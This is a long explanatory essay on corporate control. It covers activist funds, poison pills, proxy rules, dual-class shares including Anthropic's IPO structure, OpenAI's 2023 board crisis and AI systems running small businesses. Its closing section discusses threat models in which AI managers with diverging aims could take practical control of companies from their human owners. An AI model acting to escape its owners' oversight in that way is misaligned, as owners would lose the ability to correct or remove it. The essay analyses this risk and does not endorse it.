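A poison pill stops an investor from buying a large block of votes, but the investor can still ask other shareholders for their votes. Most American investors who want to change a company now do this. An activist fund typically buys 5% to 10% of the shares, tells the directors what it wants, and threatens to run candidates against them if they refuse. The threat has become more serious because few large companies still have staggered boards. Bloomberg Government's *Hostile M&A Activity Could Spur Comeback of Takeover Defenses* (2025) reports that 10% of S&P 500 companies have one, down from 60% in 2006.

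### Why votes became easier to win

In 1929 Rockefeller had to write to tens of thousands of shareholders. By 2017 institutions held about 80% of the S&P 500 by value, so an activist could meet the owners of most of a company's votes within a few weeks. Few of these institutions would start a proxy fight themselves, for the same reason that the Pennsylvania Railroad's shareholders didn't, but they do vote. Since 2003 the SEC has made mutual funds publish their votes and required investment advisers who vote on clients' behalf to do so in the clients' interest. Many institutions pay proxy advisers, chiefly Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, to study the candidates and recommend how to vote.

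Boards have also become more willing to listen. The law professor Jeffrey Gordon found that independent directors held about a fifth of board seats in 1950 and three-quarters by 2005. These directors don't owe their careers to the chief executive, and they could lose seats on other boards after a public defeat. Executives who receive much of their pay in shares also gain if an activist's plan raises the share price. Many campaigns therefore end in a settlement in which the board gives the fund a seat or two.

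The methods of shareholder activism predate the name. Burkart and Lee (2015), in *Hedge Fund Activism vs. Hostile Takeover Bids*, quote a 1976 document in which Carl Icahn proposed to buy large stakes in undervalued companies and then press for a sale, start a proxy fight, make a tender offer, or sell the stake back to the company. Activism grew from the mid-1990s while tender offers declined. It grew partly because the SEC had relaxed its rules on communication between shareholders.

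### How Engine No. 1 won seats at Exxon

In December 2020 a new fund called Engine No. 1 wrote to the board of ExxonMobil. The fund owned about 917,000 Exxon shares, or 0.02% of the company, worth roughly $40 million. It argued that Exxon had spent too much on projects with poor returns, had no credible plan for a fall in oil demand, and had too few directors with experience elsewhere in the energy industry. It calculated that Exxon's shareholders had lost 20% over ten years, even counting dividends. Exxon then reported a loss of $22.4 billion for 2020.

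Before going public with its campaign at Exxon, the fund Engine No. 1 won the support of CalSTRS, the pension fund for California's teachers, which owned far more Exxon stock. In January 2021 Engine No. 1 nominated four candidates, including the former heads of an oil refiner and a wind turbine maker, so it could appeal to investors who cared mainly about profits as well as those who cared about the climate. Exxon announced new emissions targets and added three directors of its own choosing.

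The proxy adviser ISS recommended three of the fund Engine No. 1's candidates for Exxon's board, and Glass Lewis, another proxy adviser, recommended two. At the annual meeting in May, BlackRock voted for three, and Vanguard and State Street each voted for two. These three firms were Exxon's largest shareholders and together held about a fifth of its stock. Engine No. 1 won three of the twelve seats.

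The fund could win with only 0.02% of Exxon's shares because it needed only to supply candidates and campaign for votes from other shareholders. It spent about $12.5 million, which it could recover from its stake alone only if the campaign raised Exxon's value by nearly $58 billion, about a third of the company's market value at the time. The fund probably gained more from the publicity. Within weeks of the vote, it launched an index fund and promised to use that fund's votes actively. Few funds can expect a reward like that, so the campaign is weak evidence that tiny shareholders can now afford to challenge boards.

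It is also hard to say what the new directors changed. Exxon's shares rose strongly over the next two years, but so did the price of oil. In 2023 the company agreed to buy Pioneer, a large American oil producer, for about $60 billion.

### Evidence on activist funds

Alon Brav, Wei Jiang, Frank Partnoy and Randall Thomas published the best-known study of activist hedge funds in 2008. They examined campaigns at 882 American companies between 2001 and 2006. The shares beat the market by about 7% on average from 20 days before the fund disclosed its stake to 20 days after, and they kept that gain over the following year. The funds achieved at least part of what they wanted in two-thirds of cases. The companies paid out more cash, their operating performance improved, and their chief executives left more often.

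Suppose the earlier company has a market value of $4 billion and a fund owns 6% of it. A 7% rise in the share price is worth $17 million to the fund and $263 million to the other shareholders. The economist Nickolay Gantchev estimated that a campaign ending in a proxy fight costs almost $11 million on average. The fund would make about $6 million after that cost, but it would lose money if the shares rose by less than about 4.5%. Gantchev found that the average activist's return was close to zero after campaign costs. Activists can limit these costs by settling early, and they can run similar campaigns at other companies.

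Critics, including Martin Lipton, who devised the first poison pill, say that activist funds sacrifice the long term by making companies cut research, borrow and buy back shares, then selling before the damage shows. A short-lived rise in the share price wouldn't disprove this, so Bebchuk, Brav and Jiang followed about 2,000 campaigns from 1994 to 2007 for five years each. Their 2015 study found that operating performance improved and that the initial gains in share price didn't reverse. It also found no later decline after the campaigns critics dislike most, such as those that led to more debt or less investment.

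In 2019 Ed deHaan, David Larcker and Charles McClure reported that the positive long-term returns came from the smallest fifth of activists' targets, which were worth about $22 million on average. When they gave large companies more weight, the average return was indistinguishable from zero. Activists also choose companies that have done badly, and some of these would have recovered anyway. The studies are good evidence against the claim that activists usually destroy value, but they don't establish that activists add much to large companies.

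Robin Greenwood and Michael Schor found in 2009 that the gains from activism came largely from companies that were later bought. Targets that stayed independent showed no reliable gain. If this is right, activism depends on takeovers as much as it replaces them.

### Buying control or working for it

Burkart and Lee compare an activist with a hostile bidder who faces the same scattered shareholders. Both must do costly work to improve the company, and they gain only on shares they bought before the price rose. The bidder is at a further disadvantage because, once it owns half the company, it will work as hard as any half-owner would, even though it has already paid the sellers for the results.

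In a simplified version of their model, an owner with a fraction *s* of the shares creates value of $1 billion × *s*, at a personal cost of $1 billion × *s*²/2. Both investors below bought 5% at the old price. The bidder then buys another 45% at a price that reflects the full improvement.

| | Bidder who ends with 50% | Activist who stays at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Value created for all shareholders | $500 million | $50 million |
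| Gain on the 5% bought at the old price | $25 million | $2.5 million |
| Cost of the work | $125 million | $1.25 million |
| Profit or loss | −$100 million | +$1.25 million |

If the work became more productive, so that the $1 billion in both formulas rose to $2 billion, the bidder's loss and the activist's profit would both double. The paper's central result is that as effort becomes more valuable, tender offers become less profitable and activist campaigns become more profitable. A bidder can still profit when the improvement takes little effort, as when a raider sold a conglomerate's divisions. If a breakup added $3 billion regardless of how hard the new owner worked, the bidder's toehold would gain another $150 million, and the bidder would finish $50 million ahead.

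The activist in this example makes a profit but creates only a tenth as much value. An activist can do more by persuading the board to sell the company. A negotiated merger binds every shareholder, so nobody can hold out, and the buyer has good reason to improve the company because it owns all of it. Burkart and Lee therefore describe activists as brokers of control. In 2014 the fund Pershing Square, with money from the drug company Valeant, bought 9.7% of Allergan and pushed it to sell itself to Valeant. Allergan chose another buyer, Actavis, and Pershing Square and Valeant reportedly made about $2.6 billion on their stake. Pickens had profited at Gulf in much the same way.

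The model leaves out freeze-out mergers, so it understates what a bidder can earn unless the board can delay the merger for years.

### Pills and bylaws aimed at activists

Boards have adapted the pill to deal with smaller stakes. In November 2026 the investors Ronald Burkle and Kenneth Abdalla disclosed that they held 12.9% of Momentus, a space infrastructure company, planned to buy more, and might seek changes to its board, management or strategy. According to Hedgeweek's *Momentus adopts poison pill after investors build 12.9% stake*, the board adopted a one-year pill the next day, with a trigger at 10%. The two can keep their existing shares, but buying more could trigger the dilution. Momentus had already rejected Burkle's attempt to buy 1.9 million new shares, which would have raised the pair's disclosed stake to about 19%.

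Its chairman, John Rood, said the board wanted to stop anyone from taking control on the open market without paying a premium. That concern is reasonable because shareholders who sell to a buyer gradually building a stake get only the market price. But a low trigger also makes an election campaign less attractive, even though it doesn't take away anyone's vote.

In the first section's example, a $10 million campaign would add $100 million to a company's value if it succeeded. An activist with 30% of the shares would expect to profit if the chance of winning were above one in three. If a poison pill limits the activist to 12.5%, the chance has to be above 80%.

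Directors of Empery Digital, a listed company that held Bitcoin, discussed this effect openly. In January 2026 Empery's shares traded at 73% of the value of its Bitcoin, so anyone who could buy control at that price and sell the coins would make 37% before costs. ATG Capital, an activist fund run by Gabi Gliksberg, bought 10.4% within weeks. In February the board adopted a pill with a 12.5% trigger. According to the official minutes, the pill would protect shareholders while the company carried out its own plan to close the gap. But *ATG Capital Opportunities Fund LP v. Lane* (Will 2026), the Delaware ruling on the dispute, also quotes AI-generated transcripts of the meeting. In them Ryan Lane, the chairman and co-chief executive, called the pill "necessary in order for the board to remain in its position" and told directors that the cap would make a proxy fight not worthwhile for ATG.

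ATG nominated nine candidates, enough to replace the whole board. Empery had an advance-notice bylaw, which requires shareholders to nominate candidates by a deadline and supply information about them. In March the directors used it to reject all nine. They suspected that ATG was secretly working with Tice Brown, another shareholder who wanted Empery to sell its Bitcoin. They also objected that ATG had not disclosed a bet against Bitcoin that hedged over 80% of its position in Empery.

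The judge, Lori Will, found it more likely than not that Gliksberg and Brown had discussed their plans for Empery. They had spoken repeatedly in January while both were buying shares, and then switched to messages that deleted themselves. But Empery's bylaws required shareholders to disclose such understandings only when proposing other business, not when nominating directors. Will ruled in August that the board could not enforce a requirement that was not in the bylaws. Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery Invalidates Board's Rejection of Activist Nomination Notice* adds that she found the rejection disproportionate and a breach of the directors' duties.

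The directors had a fair point about the hedge. A hedged fund profits when the gap closes between the share price and the value of the Bitcoin behind each share, whatever happens to Bitcoin's price, so it wants a quick sale. Shareholders who bought Empery as a way to own Bitcoin might prefer to wait. Will left the board to make that argument to voters.

Other companies can respond by writing broader bylaws, so the ruling may protect future dissidents less than it protected ATG. But judges consider a board's motives as well as a bylaw's text. *Court Permits "Do-Over" for Non-Compliant Nomination Notice under Company's Advance Notice Bylaw*, by Weinstein, Richter and Epstein, describes a May 2025 case in which directors of Ionic Digital had shrunk their board just before a proxy fight. The court let the dissidents nominate again, even though their first notice had violated the bylaw.

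Empery cancelled its poison pill in July, and by September ATG owned about 16% of the company. The fund cut its slate to four nominees for the October meeting, according to ATG Capital's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Empery Digital's Board Breached Its Fiduciary Duties* (2026). Empery's directors appealed to the Delaware Supreme Court. Law360's *Empery Faces Limited Restrictions In ATG Proxy Fight* reports that the Court of Chancery later ordered Empery to give ATG five business days' notice of certain major decisions while the two sides fought over a board seat. Empery had already sold about half of its remaining Bitcoin in July and invested in AI data centres.

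### New rules for shareholder votes

Before September 2022, each side in a contested election sent shareholders a proxy card listing its own candidates. A shareholder who wanted to vote for some candidates from each side usually had to attend the meeting. The SEC now requires each side to use a universal proxy card, which lists every candidate. A dissident must also seek votes from the holders of at least 67% of the voting power.

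With a universal card, voters can replace a weak director without accepting the dissident's whole slate. This helps a fund that wants one or two seats, and gives boards a reason to settle before shareholders start comparing individuals. A dissident may still win no seats. In 2024, Disney's shareholders voted on a universal card and rejected both candidates of the activist fund Trian, including the fund's founder, Nelson Peltz.

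Several changes since then favour managers. In February 2025 the SEC's staff warned that large investors who pressure managers, for instance by tying their votes for directors to a change of policy, may have to file the longer disclosure form meant for investors seeking influence. BlackRock and Vanguard then briefly suspended their meetings with companies. That November the staff announced that they would stop ruling on most disputes over whether a company may leave a shareholder's proposal off the ballot for the coming season of annual meetings.

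In September 2025 the SEC's staff let Exxon offer its individual shareholders a standing instruction to vote their shares as the board recommends. Shareholders can exclude contested elections from the instruction or cancel it altogether. Individuals own nearly 40% of Exxon's shares, but only about a quarter of them vote, so the instruction could regularly give the directors votes that used to go uncast.

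Proxy advisers are losing influence. Glass Lewis said in October 2025 that it would stop issuing a single standard set of recommendations in 2027. In December President Trump ordered the SEC to review its rules on proxy advisers, and in January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management business said it would replace proxy advisers with its own AI tool. If each institution judges candidates for itself, a small fund will have more people to persuade than Engine No. 1 did.

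### Twitter's pill

Hostile bids have continued, and a poison pill can still defeat one. Bloomberg Government recounts how the machine tool maker Makino adopted a pill in Japan, where they are rare, against a $1.8 billion offer from Nidec. Nidec withdrew in May 2025 after a court refused to block the pill. Twitter's board had both a pill and staggered terms in 2022 but still sold the company.

Elon Musk disclosed a stake of about 9% in Twitter on 4 April 2022, eleven days after the deadline for reporting that he had crossed 5%. The SEC later sued, alleging that the delay saved him at least $150 million because he kept buying from shareholders who didn't know about his stake. On 14 April he offered $54.20 a share for the whole company, or about $44 billion. The board adopted a poison pill with a 15% trigger the next day.

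Musk had not yet shown how he would pay. On 21 April he announced financing commitments of $46.5 billion, and four days later the board accepted his original price. The pill had given the directors time to look for a better option, but no rival had appeared, technology shares were falling, and they doubted that Twitter would soon be worth more on its own.

In July, with technology shares lower still, Musk tried to withdraw. Twitter sued to make him complete the purchase, and he gave in before the trial. When the deal closed on 27 October, he dismissed the chief executive and became the sole director. Twitter's shareholders did well mainly because their board had signed a contract that a court would enforce. A tender offer with broad conditions would have protected them much less when he changed his mind.

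### The contest for Warner Bros. Discovery

In December 2025 Warner Bros. Discovery agreed to sell its studios and streaming business to Netflix for $82.7 billion, including debt. Paramount said Warner's managers had never seriously engaged with its offers, and then made a hostile tender offer to Warner's shareholders for the whole company. It offered $30 a share in cash, or about $108.4 billion including debt, according to TV Technology's *Paramount Wins Bidding War for Warner Bros. Discovery*.

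The two offers were hard to compare because Netflix offered $27.75 a share but would also let Warner's shareholders keep shares in a separate company that owned cable channels such as CNN. Paramount's $30 was better only if those shares were worth less than $2.25. Warner's directors thought they were worth more and questioned whether Paramount's financing was secure. Ellison's father Larry, the founder of Oracle, responded by personally guaranteeing $40.4 billion. Paramount also said it would nominate its own candidates for Warner's board.

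By late January, shareholders had tendered only about 7% of Warner's shares. But the offer remained a public alternative that the directors had to keep answering, and in February Paramount raised it to $31 a share. According to TheWrap's *Warner Bros. Discovery Board Determines Paramount Skydance's $31 Per Share Offer Is 'Superior Proposal'*, this was Ellison's tenth bid. The new offer included an extra 25 cents a share for each quarter the deal remained open after September 2026, and a $7 billion payment to Warner if regulators blocked the deal.

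The Warner Bros. board declared Paramount's new offer superior on 26 February. Netflix had four business days to match it but withdrew the same day, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Warner Bros. officially deems Paramount's bid 'superior,' and Netflix withdraws*. The last dollar per share added about $2.6 billion to the cost of Paramount's offer. Paramount won because it kept improving its terms and Netflix declined to pay more. Paramount never had to buy control directly from shareholders or defeat the directors in an election.

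Paramount and Warner signed a merger agreement in late February and closed the deal on 6 October 2026. *Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery's $110 Billion Merger Closes* (Manfredi, 2026) describes a legal fight with 12 state attorneys general and the Writers Guild before the closing. *Paramount completes its takeover of Warner Bros to become one Hollywood giant* (ABC News, 2026) puts the price at $81 billion, or nearly $111 billion with debt. Ellison now runs the combined company, Skydance, with co-chief executive Ynon Kreiz.

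## Companies whose controlling votes are not for sale

Warner's directors had to keep answering Paramount because Warner's shareholders could sell their votes or use them to elect a new board. At Meta, the owner of Facebook, other shareholders can't change who runs the company in either way, because its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls more than half of the votes with less than 15% of the shares. A bidder who bought everyone else's shares would still be outvoted in board elections.

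Unlike the Pennsylvania Railroad's shareholders, who could have used their right to control the company if enough of them had acted together, Meta's outside shareholders cannot outvote Mark Zuckerberg. Only he can sell control, and he can refuse any price. Cheaper proxy fights or a ban on poison pills wouldn't help the outside shareholders, because the company never sold them a majority of the votes.

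### How little capital keeps half the votes

Dual-class shares are share classes with unequal votes, which let a minority of the capital hold a majority of the votes. In a common American version, the founders keep shares with ten votes each and the public buys shares with one. If the founders' shares are a fraction *f* of the total, their fraction of the votes is

10*f* / (10*f* + 1 − *f*)

If the founders' shares carry 10 votes each and all other shares carry one, the founders hold half the votes when 10*f* = 1 − *f*, where *f* is their fraction of the capital. They therefore need one eleventh of the capital, or about 9.1%. With 20 votes a share, they would need one twenty-first, or about 4.8%.

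In a company with 100 million shares, a holder of about 9.1 million ten-vote shares has control if the rest carry one vote each. A bidder who bought all the other shares at $50 each would spend more than $4.5 billion and still have a minority of the votes. Founders who start with 20% of the shares, all with ten votes, have 71% of the votes. If the shares they sell convert to one vote each, they can sell more than half of their holding before they lose control.

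Some companies also issue shares with no votes, so they can raise money or pay employees without weakening anyone's control. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has all three kinds. Davis reports that the asset manager BlackRock owns 6.1% of Alphabet, worth roughly $130 billion, but has 2.5% of the votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have controlled a majority of the votes since Google went public in 2004. At SpaceX, only the holders of a separate class of stock can remove Elon Musk as chairman or chief executive, and Musk owns most of that class.

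### Grossman and Hart on the price of a vote

Economists had often assumed that each share should carry one vote, but had not shown why. In *One Share/One Vote and the Market for Corporate Control*, Grossman and Hart (1987; journal version 1988) based an argument on what a bidder has to pay. They divided the benefits of control into security benefits and private benefits. Security benefits are the total value of the company's securities. Private benefits, which include perks and favourable deals with the controller's other businesses, go only to whoever is in control.

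In their example, a company is worth $100 million under its present managers. A bidder would reduce its value to $3 million but gain $1 million in private benefits. If every share has one vote, the bidder needs half of the shares, which will be worth $1.5 million after the takeover. The bidder can therefore pay at most $2.5 million for them, which values the whole company at $5 million. Shareholders who expect such an offer to fail will keep their shares.

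Now suppose one class of shares has all the votes and 1% of the profits, and a second class has the other 99%. The voting shares are worth $1 million under the present managers, so their holders will accept $1.01 million. The bidder gets shares that will be worth $30,000, plus the private $1 million, and gains $20,000. The non-voting shares fall from $99 million to less than $3 million, and their owners cannot vote on the takeover. A one-share, one-vote rule prevents this by making a bidder buy a large part of the profits that the takeover would destroy.

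One share, one vote isn't always best for shareholders. Suppose a bidder would make the company worth $100 million and gain $10 million privately, while the present managers make it worth $60 million and value their own position at $8 million. Under one share, one vote, the managers can't afford to compete, so the bidder need not share any of the private gain. If the voting shares carried no right to profits, the managers could offer up to $8 million for half of them, and the bidder would have to pay shareholders more than that. Grossman and Hart thought such cases were unusual, because the law usually keeps private benefits small.

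Grossman and Hart's first example also describes a danger that Meta's shareholders don't face, since no looter can buy Zuckerberg's votes cheaply on the market. But the shareholders also lose the chance of a takeover by a good bidder. A survey that Grossman and Hart cite found 78 listed companies with unequal voting rights in the mid-1980s, and in most of them the people in charge had enough votes to block any change of control. Grossman and Hart inferred that these were mainly families who got large private benefits from running the business. If the benefits had been small, the families could have left control of the company open to bidders and taken a payment for leaving.

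### The founders' case

When Google went public, Page told investors in an open letter that they would have little say over its decisions. He argued that this would make the company harder to take over and let its managers pursue projects with distant and uncertain payoffs. Boards make the same long-term argument for the poison pill, but it is stronger here in that investors in a dual-class company know about the unequal votes when they buy, and can pay less if they dislike them, whereas many companies' shareholders found out about the pill only after their board had adopted one.

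Investors have not been very reluctant to buy shares in such companies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter. In 2025, 41% of companies that went public in America had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Among technology companies that have gone public since 1980, those with dual-class shares outperformed similar stocks by some 19 percentage points in the three years after listing, while those with a single class underperformed by 2.4 points. This is some evidence against the idea that founders' control ruins companies. But founders with the most promising businesses are in the best position to demand extra votes, and three years is too short to show what happens when a founder's judgement declines.

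Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued in 2017 that the case for leaving a founder in control weakens over time. A founder who is the best person to run a company at 30 may not be at 60, and there is less reason to trust founders as they sell their shares. A founder with 10% of the capital bears only $10 million of the loss from a pet project that costs the company $100 million. Bebchuk and Kastiel would still allow dual-class shares, but they wanted the extra votes to expire after a fixed period unless the other shareholders agreed to extend them.

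### Anthropic's five classes of stock

The AI developer Anthropic went further than ten votes a share when it filed to go public in October 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
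| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders, which has the only share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the only share | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

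The trust elects four of the seven directors. The general vote elects the other three and decides most other shareholder questions. The filing warns that Class A shareholders will usually be unable to change the result of a shareholder vote, "regardless of how they vote".

The founders' holdings help explain why they wanted a special share. By Lichtenberg's figures, each owns about 240 million Class A shares, together roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company. If their shares had ten votes each and all others had one, they would hold about 52% of the votes before the gifts and 17% afterwards. The Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes whether or not they give their stock away, and *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that issuing more stock cannot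 dilute it.

The founders could still lose this power. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, and public investors could decide the result. The share also disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders still at the company. The board will then become staggered, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. The trust's share has no expiry date, so even then a bidder who bought all the Class A stock could not elect most of the directors.

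Investors do not choose the trustees, who elect their own successors. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, an early October post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) found nothing in the company's charter that let other shareholders override the trust. The charter did require Anthropic to warn the trust before certain events, such as the transfer of a majority of the shares. The agreement governing the trust was not public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the October filing that insiders, meaning the founders and employees together, can overrule the trust.

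The offering raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares opened on 19 November at $111.50, 34% above the offer price (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). Buyers evidently wanted the profits enough to accept having no control, though nobody knows what they would have paid for both.

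### Protecting a safety mission from a bid

Anthropic's legal form requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The case for shielding such a company from takeovers follows from Manne's own logic. Suppose the company whose shares trade at $40 could make them worth $60 by selling a product that its managers consider dangerous. In Manne's sense the company is poorly managed, because a feasible alternative would raise its share price. A bidder could offer $50, replace the managers and launch the product. The sellers and the bidder would each gain $1 billion, and the people the product harmed would have no part in the deal.

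This resembles Shleifer and Summers's argument about broken promises, except that the losers may have no ties to the company. Anthropic has made choices of this kind. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), a republished Reuters article, reports that the company restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and chose not to build image and video generators. It decided against the generators partly to save computing power for research. A raider could reverse both decisions if the controlling votes were for sale.

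Grossman and Hart's division of benefits doesn't cover this case, because the gains from caution go neither to the controller alone nor to the shareholders. Their rule maximises the value of a company's securities, so it is a poor guide when the company's decisions could do great harm to others.

But founders who are protected from shareholders are also free to abandon the mission, and sometimes it is the shareholders who want more caution. Zuckerberg's votes protected him from such investors at Meta. According to the Reuters article, the company for years resisted activist shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns on that subject.

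Anthropic's trust is supposed to guard against this, since its trustees have no financial stake and can replace most of the board. How firmly they would act is uncertain. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (2026) notes that one trustee left in August to become an Anthropic executive. No voting structure removes the pressure from competitors, customers and employees, and in 2023 such pressure defeated the board of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival.

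### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, the business that makes ChatGPT. The nonprofit's directors chose their own successors, and investors in the business had no vote. On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal power to do this, and nobody could call a shareholder meeting to reverse the decision.

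Investors began pressing for Altman's return that weekend. On Monday Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, announced that it would hire him and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had resigned in protest. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Besides loyalty, the employees probably had a financial motive, because many had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. By late Tuesday the board had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left.

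The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal and found that the directors had acted within their discretion, although Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. The board therefore had the right to remove Altman but couldn't do so without unacceptable consequences. This made him entrenched, even though no share class or poison pill protected him.

Most of OpenAI's value depended on researchers who could resign, whereas the oil that Standard Oil of California acquired with Gulf stayed in the ground whoever ran the company. Microsoft had the computers and a licence to the technology that the researchers would need to resume their work. After dismissing the chief executive, the board could not compel 700 others to work for his successor. It also handled the dismissal badly, giving the staff few reasons and naming two interim chief executives in three days. A better-prepared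 board might have succeeded, so the episode doesn't prove that owners can never dismiss a popular founder.

### The $97.4 billion offer

In February 2025 Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and was suing it, led a group of investors that offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, including its control of the business. Altman was already planning a reorganisation in which the nonprofit would give up control in return for a stake. The directors unanimously rejected the offer within days, and the chairman, Bret Taylor, said OpenAI was not for sale.

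Musk could not bypass the directors, as Air Products had tried to do at Airgas, because a nonprofit has no shareholders to tender shares to him or vote for his candidates. The directors owed their duties to the nonprofit's charitable purpose. The state officials who supervise charities could challenge a misuse of its assets but could not force the board to take the highest bid.

Musk's group had the money to buy control of OpenAI but could find no one with both the right to sell it and the wish to do so. A change in the law could in principle solve that problem by giving someone a vote. It would not have helped the directors who tried to remove Altman in 2023. They had the right to remove him but could not get the staff and investors to accept it, so they needed either a successor the staff would work for or a way to keep the business running without the staff.

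The offer may still have influenced the reorganisation, because it put a public price on what the nonprofit was about to give up. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI said that the nonprofit would keep control. It completed the reorganisation that October. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new public benefit corporation, a stake then valued at roughly $130 billion. Microsoft had about 27%. The foundation also kept the power to appoint and replace the corporation's directors, who can dismiss Altman.

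## Whether human owners could remove AI managers

OpenAI's directors found in 2023 that the legal power to dismiss a chief executive is of little use if the business can't run without the people who want that executive back. Owners could face a similar difficulty if AI systems made the decisions that directors and executives now make. An AI manager would have no shares or votes with which to block its removal, but the owners might not know how to run the company without it.

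### Businesses that AI systems already run

Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, has put AI systems in charge of several small businesses. In April 2026 it opened a café in Stockholm run by "Mona", an agent based on Google's Gemini model, with a budget of $21,000. Mona advertised for staff, arranged electricity and internet, got a permit for outdoor seating and sent the baristas instructions over Slack. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Andon Labs suspected that the model's limited memory caused such mistakes, because Mona lost track of old orders and placed them again. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by mid-May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent over $16,000.

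The café was still unprofitable in November. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that it made fewer than 10 sales on most days, and that on many of those days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

At Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, an AI manager called Luna fired an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market Andon Labs. This caution is fair, since the company designs and publicises its own tests.

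In its latest test, on 30 November, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. Each business had a bank account, a debit card and a way to take payments, but no human could help and the models could not approach strangers to sell to them (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). After 77 hours all 15 businesses had lost money. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* reports that the Claude businesses made 11 sales in total and lost an average of $203 each, while the Gemini businesses made one sale and lost an average of $256 each. GPT-6.2 Astra came first because its businesses lost the least, an average of $89 each, although they sold nothing.

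Few new businesses make a profit in three days, so these results are weak evidence of how an AI system would run an established company. They are even weaker evidence of whether owners could remove one, because Andon Labs set up the businesses and operates the platform they run on, so it can presumably switch off a manager whenever it likes.

### What company law allows

Company law still puts humans above any AI manager. Delaware requires every director to be a natural person, and Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, finds the same limit across American states. Under the Model Business Corporation Act, a template for state laws, shareholders can unanimously abolish the board, but control then stays with them. An AI system can make every business decision at a Delaware corporation only if the human directors allow it, and they can withdraw that permission.

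In practice, directors may stop checking an AI manager's decisions. Fagan expects that once software outperforms human specialists, directors could meet their legal duties by confirming that it still does, much as people no longer check a pocket calculator's results by hand. The directors would keep their authority over the AI manager but gradually lose the skill to use it, leaving that authority as latent as the votes of the Pennsylvania Railroad's shareholders.

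A limited liability company (LLC) may offer a way around the rule about directors. Someone could form an LLC, sign an operating agreement that binds it to do whatever a program decides, and then withdraw, leaving the company with no members. Under the uniform act on LLCs, such a company dissolves after 90 days, but Fagan argues that the operating agreement may override this. New York allows 180 days, or another period that the agreement sets. If the company could lawfully continue for longer, which remains uncertain, it would have no owners to dismiss its manager.

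In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which AI systems would run but identifiable humans, listed in a public record, would have to own. Every contract or payment would need a digital certificate unique to the company, so that outsiders could tell whether it really came from the A-corp. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise companies that software partly governs, but no state has created an A-corp.

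### Whether ownership would give control

Pessimists compare human owners to the landed aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and dominated politics, yet they lost that position within two centuries, partly because the best returns came from factories and railways that other people started. Managers already have an advantage over investors because they know the business from the inside and focus on one company, while investors spread their attention over many. AI managers would also work faster, might be more intelligent, and could coordinate with each other more easily. On this view, humans could keep legal ownership of companies long after losing practical control.

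One weakness of the comparison is that nobody designed the industrialists to serve the landowners, whereas developers do try to design AI systems to serve their users. If developers succeed, owners benefit from a manager who knows more than they do. So the pessimists' case depends on AI managers having at least slightly different aims from the owners. Some difference seems likely, since one has always existed between owners and human managers.

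*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader argument. As Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, the economy, culture and the state could each drift away from human preferences as AI systems take over work that people now do, even if no AI system seizes power. Institutions serve people partly because they need people, and ordinary incentives would gradually remove that need. The votes, courts and regulators that shareholders rely on might then all weaken together.

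Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, is much more confident about property. The essay predicts that once machines can do all the work, wealth will concentrate among the people who start rich and save most. It treats AI entrepreneurs as capital that people own and pass down, and assumes that the best AI advisers will invest on their owners' behalf. Both assumptions require the AI systems to be faithful, so Trammell largely takes for granted that owners can control their AI managers, which the pessimists dispute.

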